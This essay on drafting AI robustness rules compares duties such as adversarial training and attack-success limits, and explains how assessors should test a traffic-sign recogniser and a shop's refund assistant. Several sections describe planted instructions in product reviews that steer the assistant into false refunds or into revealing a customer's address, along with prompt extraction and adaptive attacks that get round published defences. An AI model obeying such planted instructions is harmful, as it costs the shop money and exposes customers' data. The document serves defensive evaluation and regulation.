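| Evaluation duty | Review the threat and carry out its own conclusions | The software firm does the same, and may add filters or cut permissions; the others have no duty | Whether the conclusions are sound | Conclude every six months that nothing more is needed |
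| Attack limit | Bring wrong readings below the limit by any means | The software firm brings the whole assistant below the limit; the others have no direct duty | Attacks outside Schedule 1, and later changes by the shop | Prepare for the tester's stickers or phrases |
| Attack limit with a list | Meet the limit, and apply or explain each measure | The software firm does the same, and explains why it can't retrain the model; the others have no direct duty | Attacks that neither schedule anticipates | Prepare for the test and copy standard explanations |

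The bare duty could make the assistant less safe. The software firm can't train the developer's model, so its simplest way to comply is to switch to a small model that it can download and retrain. It could run a few hundred attacks, fine-tune on the results and truthfully report that it had done adversarial training. The new assistant might still be much easier to fool than the old one, because the developer of the original model may have spent heavily on training it against attacks. Changing "shall train the model" to "shall ensure that somebody has trained the model" would remove this problem, but the firm could then comply by submitting a sentence copied from the developer's website.

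The qualified duty avoids that result but achieves very little, because the software firm has an obvious reason why training is not appropriate and does not have to do anything in its place. The recogniser's supplier has a weaker excuse, but it might argue that attacks on signs are rare, and an inspector who disagreed would have no figure to cite.

An evaluation duty at least makes the software firm think about permissions and filters, which it controls. But the checks that HITRUST suggests to assessors show the duty's weakness. Assessors inspect the evaluation record, confirm that the organisation has put in place whatever it found necessary, and look for evidence that it repeated the evaluation on time. HITRUST also suggests measuring the percentage of the organisation's models that have been evaluated, but a firm could score 100% even if every evaluation reached the wrong conclusion. The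 drafter can make this harder by naming the attacks each evaluation must cover and requiring test results for each.

A supplier can meet the attack limit with any defence that works. If checking sign readings against a map catches most of the false ones, the supplier can use the map and keep its model's accuracy on ordinary signs. But the tester has to examine the system as the car will use it, with the map connected.

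Under the last sample clause, a firm can omit a measure if it gives a good explanation, but it must always meet the limit. Without that priority, the clause would only require firms to evaluate their systems and fill in a longer form. Listing the measures in order of cost would let a small firm begin with the cheapest and explain why it stopped where it did. For example, Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues describe a sequence of defences against prompts built from unusual characters: a fixed input filter, then one that engineers adjust after tests, and finally retraining, which they call more robust but costly.

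CEN-CENELEC's draft may eventually supply some of what these schedules need. Its scope statement says it will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given goal, and its contents include a clause on acceptance criteria for tests. If the final criteria contain figures, a drafter could refer to them. If they only require the provider to set its own figures, the regulator would still have to write Schedule 1.

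### Who should carry the duty

The table shows a gap in all five clauses, which bind only the provider (the software firm) even though the model developer and the shop control things it can't. One answer is to make each company responsible for what it can change and to require it to tell the others what they need to know.

The software firm should be responsible for meeting the attack limit, because it chooses the model, the filters and the tools, and so decides how they work together. A shop can't reasonably test all of this, and the model's developer doesn't know that the model will be paying refunds.

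The model developer should test the model against planted instructions, retrain it or add safeguards if the results warrant it, and tell its customers how often attacks succeeded and which safeguards were on during the tests. It should also give notice before it changes the model, since a change can invalidate the software firm's test result. ETSI recommends that developers help operators with such changes, for instance by offering early access to a new version.

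The shop's duty can be limited to keeping the assistant within the settings that the software firm tested and reporting incidents. If the firm tested the assistant with a €200 refund ceiling and the shop raises it to €2,000, the attack success rate may not change, but each successful attack could cost ten times as much.

The AI Act places most of its robustness-related duties on providers. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues count 23 such duties, of which 15 fall on providers of high-risk systems and four on providers of general-purpose models. Only two involve deployers, and both concern serious incidents.

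To require information sharing, a drafter could copy parts of AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. When a company takes over as provider of a high-risk system, the original provider normally has to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and give it targeted technical access, including for testing. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the system's provider covering the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for contracts with suppliers. Neither duty covers an ordinary shop's AI assistant, and a small software firm has little power to negotiate such terms with a large developer. The drafter would therefore have to write the developer's duty into the rule.

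Another part of Article 25 would work badly here. Under it, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market becomes the system's provider, though a contract can allocate the obligations differently. Shops usually put their own names on customer-service assistants, so under the same rule the furniture shop would have a duty to train or test a model whose weights it does not have. Duties about training should instead fall on whoever controls the weights.

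Retraining can also shift responsibility. Under Article 25, a company that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider, so a company that buys a system and retrains it to make it safer might take on all of a provider's duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Until those guidelines exist, a drafter should say whether adversarial training alone counts as a substantial modification. A sensible rule would require whoever changes the weights to repeat the tests, without making that company responsible for the rest of the system.

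Sometimes the supplier won't provide any information. ETSI lets an operator use a poorly documented or poorly secured model if the operator justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk and adds controls. One justification ETSI gives as an example is the lack of another supplier, which makes the rule a weak protection in a market with few suppliers. A stricter clause would require the software firm to assume that every planted instruction will succeed and to set the assistant's permissions accordingly. The assistant could still answer questions about delivery times, but staff would have to approve every refund.

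### Open-weight models

If the developer publishes the weights, the software firm can do the adversarial training itself, and a duty on whoever controls the weights would apply to the firm. But it may still lack the skills and budget, so a limit on successful attacks remains more useful than a requirement to train.

The developer, on the other hand, loses control of the model after release. It can publish a safer version but can't make anybody install it, and its filters aren't part of the weights. Its duty therefore has to take effect before release. The developer should test the model without filters, publish the results and describe the attacks that still work. ETSI's guide similarly advises a small organisation releasing a language model to consider how others might use the model and what safeguards would protect them.

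Anyone who then fine-tunes the model should test it again. For example, the software firm might train an open model on 5,000 old customer conversations to make it sound friendlier. This training rewards helpfulness and contains no attacks, so the model may become easier to manipulate, and the original developer can't know about this or prevent it. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes a similar division of responsibility under the AI Act. A company whose changes are large enough to make it the provider of a modified general-purpose model has obligations only for the modification.

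Drafters often exempt open-source software from duties on suppliers. Article 25 exempts free and open-source tools and components from the written agreement, but not general-purpose models. This distinction also makes sense for adversarial training, because a volunteer who publishes a small image filter can hardly negotiate with everyone who downloads it, while the company behind a large language model can publish one set of test results for all its users.

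### Which clause does best

For the traffic-sign recogniser, the attack limit works best because one company controls the model, the drafter can describe the stickers, and a tester can put them on real signs. To meet the limit, the supplier might well have to train on something like stickers, which worked in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but it could also use a map or a better camera. Adding the list would mostly create paperwork, because the supplier already has good reason to consider those measures.

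For the assistant, the attack limit with a list works best, if the drafter adds the duties of the developer and the shop. No schedule can describe every sentence an attacker might write, so the assistant could meet the limit and still fail against a new trick. With the list, the software firm must also consider human approval and other restrictions that reduce the damage from attacks nobody has thought of. For adversarial training, the firm would attach the developer's results and explain that it can't change the weights.

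Both choices depend on having an independent tester. Where none exists yet, a requirement to evaluate is the best available first step for either system, as long as it specifies the attacks and someone outside the company reads the reasons.

Evidence from roads could change the choice of requirement for the recogniser. If recognisers passed the test but then misread altered signs in traffic, the limit alone would give false assurance, and the list would justify its paperwork. If surveys showed that people almost never attack signs, even the test might cost more than it saved, and an evaluation duty would be enough. A named training method would make sense if several suppliers used the same one, all passed the test comfortably, and small suppliers couldn't afford the tests. The regulator could then accept that method as proof of compliance.

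For the assistant, the most useful evidence would come from developers who trained two copies of the same model, one with attacks and one without, and let outsiders attack both. If the copy trained with attacks resisted them much better, including unfamiliar ones, that would justify requiring model developers to do adversarial training. If the difference were small, or if restricting permissions prevented nearly all the harm anyway, the drafter could take adversarial training off the list and let the developer decide.

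## Judging whether the requirement has been met

If the supplier of the traffic-sign recogniser and the firm behind the shop assistant both report using adversarial training, an assessor can confirm from training records that it happened, which attacks were used and how much training was done, but would have to test the models to find out whether it helped.

### What training records can establish

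For the recogniser, the assessor would ask for the training code, the altered pictures, the logs, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The assessor can learn from these which attack the supplier used, its budget and strength, the share of altered pictures in the data, and the answers the supplier trained the model to give. The assessor should also compare the digital fingerprint of the final checkpoint with that of the model on sale, because the supplier could otherwise show records for one model and sell another.

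The logs should include how often the attack succeeded when training began. An attack that fooled the recogniser on 60% of pictures gave training plenty to correct, while one that fooled it on 1% was probably too weak to teach it much.

The assessor needs some assurance that nobody has edited the records. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes TS 104 033, a specification under which computing platforms protect AI-related logs from alteration or deletion and provide verifiable records of a model's training history. This protection can't show that an entry was accurate when the developer wrote it. To check that, the assessor can restart training from one checkpoint, repeat the logged steps and see whether the result closely matches the next checkpoint.

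### Setting up the test

The assessor should define the threat before seeing any results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A developer may keep a small secret, such as a random key, if the developer can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. The hidden instructions for a shop's chatbot would be a poor secret, since a customer may coax the chatbot into repeating them.

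Specifying the threat in advance is fair to both sides because the supplier can't later dismiss a successful attack as out of scope, and the assessor can't fail the recogniser for an attack it was never meant to withstand.

Next, the assessor attacks both the trained model and the checkpoint saved before adversarial training. If the stickers fool neither, the attack may be faulty. The best comparison is with a copy that had the same amount of extra training on ordinary examples, so that the only difference is whether the training included attacks. Few developers will have made such a copy unless the rule required it, but a rule can at least make them keep the earlier checkpoint.

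Small tests give only a rough idea of the improvement. If 40 of 200 independent attempts succeed before training and 20 of another 200 succeed after it, the success rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points.

The assessor must also measure ordinary performance. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy without an attack and, for systems that reject suspicious inputs, showing how accuracy on ordinary inputs changes as the system rejects more inputs. For an assistant, the assessor must also measure how often it finishes a customer's task during an attack. An assistant that stops work whenever it meets a planted instruction pays no false refunds, but anyone who can post a product review can stop it from working. Talluri cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, completed 69% of users' tasks normally but only 45%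 under prompt injection.

### Attacks the model has not seen

Testing a model only with the attacks used in training is likely to overestimate its robustness, according to Carlini and colleagues, because the model may have adapted to those attacks alone. Setting aside a random share of those attacks for testing doesn't solve this. If a developer writes 1,000 planted instructions from ten templates and sets aside 200 at random, the model will almost certainly have trained on every template. The assessor should hold out whole templates, and preferably a tool and a language as well, and keep them hidden from the developer.

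The test also needs an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and designs attacks against it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got round all thirteen defences they examined, even though each had passed peer review at a leading conference and its developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr and colleagues first read each paper for reasons the defence might still fail. In most cases they then gave the attack a new objective, ran it, and revised it based on the results. A developer's statement that it tried adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and somebody with no stake in the product should repeat the testing.

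Few people are good at breaking defences, so assessors will be tempted to leave the work to AI agents. Talluri cites a 2025 study in which the best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises in breaking defences but broke only 13% of defences in real code. Newer agents may do much better, but given this gap, it seems wise to test any agent on realistic defences that people have already broken.

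When a tester uses several attacks, averaging their success rates understates the danger. Suppose two attacks each fool the recogniser on 20 of 100 signs. If they fool different signs, an attacker who picks the better attack for each sign succeeds on 40. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting a case as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds.

### How much a clean result proves

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make a clean result only 5% likely. For 300 attempts with no success,

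$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. A single success in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

A success rate of 1% is dangerous if attackers can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

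$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

If each attack has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success after 300 attempts is about 95%. One success may be tolerable if the assistant limits each refund to €200, but may not be if it can reveal a customer's address.

Requiring that no attack succeed can also cause good products to fail. To show with 95% confidence that attacks on the assistant succeed less than 0.5% of the time, an assessor needs 598 attempts with no successes. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1%, one-fifth of the limit, would pass that test only 55% of the time. A larger test that allows a few successes better separates good assistants from bad ones. With 3,000 attempts and up to eight successes allowed, the same assistant would pass more than 99% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 4% of the time.

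These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but attacks on language models often aren't. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of 30 rewordings of each of ten templates, and all rewordings of a template succeed or fail together. Then the tester has effectively made ten attempts, and the upper bound is 26%.

Even a properly independent sample is weak evidence of how a system will hold up against a determined attacker, who doesn't choose attacks at random. Suppose one planted instruction in 10,000 always works. A random sample of 300 would include it about 3% of the time. An attacker who finds it by searching, or reads about it online, can use it every time. In a more extreme example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

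The choice of attack can therefore matter far more than the number of attempts. Talluri cites work in which researchers raised an attack's success rate against a defended language model from 2% to 50% by changing what the attack optimised for. More attempts with the old attack would only have measured the 2% more precisely. The bound covers only attacks like those tested, so the assessor's report should name the attacks and state what access the tester had, along with the success rate.

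### Why audit failures make poor evidence later

Suppose 12 of the 400 attacks in an audit succeed against an assistant. The developer trains the assistant on those 12, and when the assessor repeats the same 400 attacks, all of them fail. A model that had only memorised the 12 cases would produce the same result, but 3% of new attacks on it would still succeed. If the assessor used 400 new attacks of the same kinds, the chance of them all failing against that model would be about one in 200,000.

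The developer still needs to know what went wrong. The assessor can sort the failures by type, give the developer some types to train on, and withhold others for the retest. The old cases are still useful for checking whether a later update has brought back a known failure, but they no longer measure how often attacks succeed.

Developers can learn even from sealed tests if they can keep changing the model and resubmitting it until it passes. The assessor should limit the number of retests, draw new cases for each, and report every result. New cases still can't rule out a fault that appears only outside tests.

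### Signs of false robustness

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the tester ran it badly. It can also fail because the defence obscures the gradients that the attack relies on, as seven of the defences that Athalye and colleagues re-examined in 2018 did. Carlini and colleagues list signs of these problems, mainly for image classifiers. The last column applies the same reasoning to language models.

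| Sign in a classifier | Likely explanation | Matching sign in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack | The many-step search is going wrong | A single prompt works better than an automated search that starts from it |
| A larger budget lowers the success rate or leaves it unchanged | The attack is flawed | Extra attempts or turns make no difference |
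| An attack with no limit on changes still fails | The tester is applying it incorrectly | The assistant pays no refund even when the tester writes all its instructions, perhaps because the refund tool is disconnected |
| Attacks without gradients beat those that use them | The model hides its gradients | People using only the chat beat an automated attack that has the weights |
| Inputs made on a similar model work better than direct attacks | The model hides its gradients | Prompts written for another model beat prompts tailored to this one |
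| Random changes fool the model where the attack failed | The attack misses easy failures | Simple rewording or ordinary customers' messages cause failures |
| The model resists only the attack used in training | Training was too narrow | The model resists known prompts but not paraphrases, translations or attacks through other tools |

Good results against known attack prompts alone are the evidence most likely to mislead a buyer of a language model. Gemini 2.5 resisted most old attacks but often failed against new ones. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that an application can't rely on the model alone, because simple variations on known attacks succeed.

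*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example of healthy test results. The defended classifier kept 76.81% accuracy against a one-step attack and 44.83% against a 40-step attack. Pictures altered using another network were less effective than the 40-step attack, leaving accuracy at 70.13%. Repeatedly doubling the attack's budget lowered accuracy to 26.59%, 14.66% and then 8.12%, and a very large budget reduced it to zero. On pictures where the main attack had failed, 100,000 random changes to each picture also failed to fool the classifier.

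Those results give no sign of hidden gradients, but AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, still lowered accuracy from 44.83% to 39.43%. So a classifier can pass every check for hidden gradients and be less robust than its developer's main test suggests.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could pass it, and the method of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest then known, didn't meet every item. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that checking for a list of signs reveals little about what is wrong with a model's gradients and makes models hard to compare. It proposes measuring how much the gradients are hidden instead.

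Talluri offers a screening tool for hidden gradients and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have them. That figure doesn't show how many cases the tool missed. He also cites evidence that TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under some training settings, so an assessor should run these checks even when a developer used a reputable method. If there is a warning sign, the assessor should try further attacks before passing or failing the model.

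### What access each check needs

| Check | Weights | Logs and other records | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the training took place | Fingerprint of the released model; checkpoints to repeat a stretch of training | Code, training data, logs | An engineer to explain the run |
| Comparison with the earlier version | Both versions, or a way to query both | Settings and safeguards for each version | Someone to run the older version |
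| Gradient attack | Full access | Attack settings used in training | Brief help with setup |
| Attack using the model's confidence scores | None | The scores for each answer | Brief help with setup |
| Attack using only final answers | None | None | Permission to send a great many queries |
| Held-out prompts | None | A list of training attacks, to avoid overlap | Confirmation of which safeguards are on |
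| Adaptive attack | Full access where possible | Design documents and safeguard logs | Time with the engineers who built the defence |
| Ordinary performance | None | Typical requests with personal data removed | Someone who can judge the answers |

Attacks without access to the model's weights are slower and, according to Carlini and colleagues, can need more than 100,000 queries. A provider that blocks the tester's account after 500 queries therefore prevents the check. For gradient attacks, they suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often, which would mean the first run was too short.

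Access to code also saves time. When Athalye and colleagues examined the 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating the rebuilt versions. An assessor who has to reconstruct a product from its documentation may also end up testing a slightly different one.

The software firm rents its model, so it can't give its assessor the weights. The assessor could run the attacks on the model developer's servers, or use an independent report on the model and then test the complete assistant. If the assessor does neither, they should say that the tester saw only inputs and outputs. Resistance to an attacker who has the weights implies resistance to one who doesn't, but the reverse is not true.

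### How schemes assess today

Certification schemes rely heavily on documents. HITRUST's draft procedures cover five levels for each requirement, from whether a policy exists to how the organisation manages the problems it finds. At the policy level, even an undocumented policy can count. For the requirement that mentions adversarial training, none of HITRUST's suggested tests involves attacking a model.

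These procedures suit a requirement that sets no level of resistance. They are illustrative, so an assessor could also ask for attack results. But the certificate doesn't prove to a customer that somebody tried to break the model and failed.

In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post for the UK government department that helped develop ETSI's baseline standard, Hall describes the standard as setting "clear, testable requirements" and making audit evidence easier to produce. Wired-Gov reported that the matching conformity assessment, TS 104 216, was still in development. An assessor should check whether ETSI has since published it, and whether it specifies attacks and pass marks for the duty to "withstand" adversarial attacks. If it only lists documents to inspect, two assessors could still reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

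An assurance case lets the assessor connect documents to test results. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues add "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, to the usual claims and evidence. One of their two examples concerns a model that translates computer code. The evidence includes scans for common security holes and tests of whether the translated program still works. One defeater is that an attacker may find complex edge cases that the safeguards don't cover.

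Their other example, on ordinary language, divides attacks into those written by people and those generated by a program, and assigns filters to each. If a new attack gets through and only the model's developer could fix it by retraining, the firm using the model restricts the system until it has a better solution. Both examples are illustrations without measured results, so they show how to organise an argument but not whether the defences work.

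For the shop assistant, the main claim might be that fewer than 0.5% of attacks through the chat or a product review cause a false refund. The evidence could be the 3,000-attempt test and the refund tool's settings. Defeaters would include a new family of attacks or a shop connecting the assistant to its email. If the firm cites adversarial training, the assessor can ask for the comparison with the earlier version. Without that comparison, the training may still have helped, but the other evidence has to be enough to support the claim.

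### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues note that further training calls for new evidence, even if it was meant to make the model safer. A new filter, tool or set of instructions can also change the result, so the assessor should repeat the attacks on the whole system after any of these changes.

Events outside the company can also make a result out of date. When researchers publish a new kind of attack, the assessor can retest the system against only that attack. If it succeeds more often than the rule allows, the system no longer meets the requirement. A security incident should lead to a wider retest, because it may reveal a weakness that the original threat description left out.

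Testing at fixed intervals catches changes that nobody reported. The six-month interval in HITRUST's draft would be reasonable for the assistant. The recogniser might need less frequent tests if its model and camera stay the same, although new attacks could still require an earlier test. Between full tests, the software firm can rerun a few old attacks every week. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the model's developer has altered the model without notice, and the firm could ask for another test with new cases.
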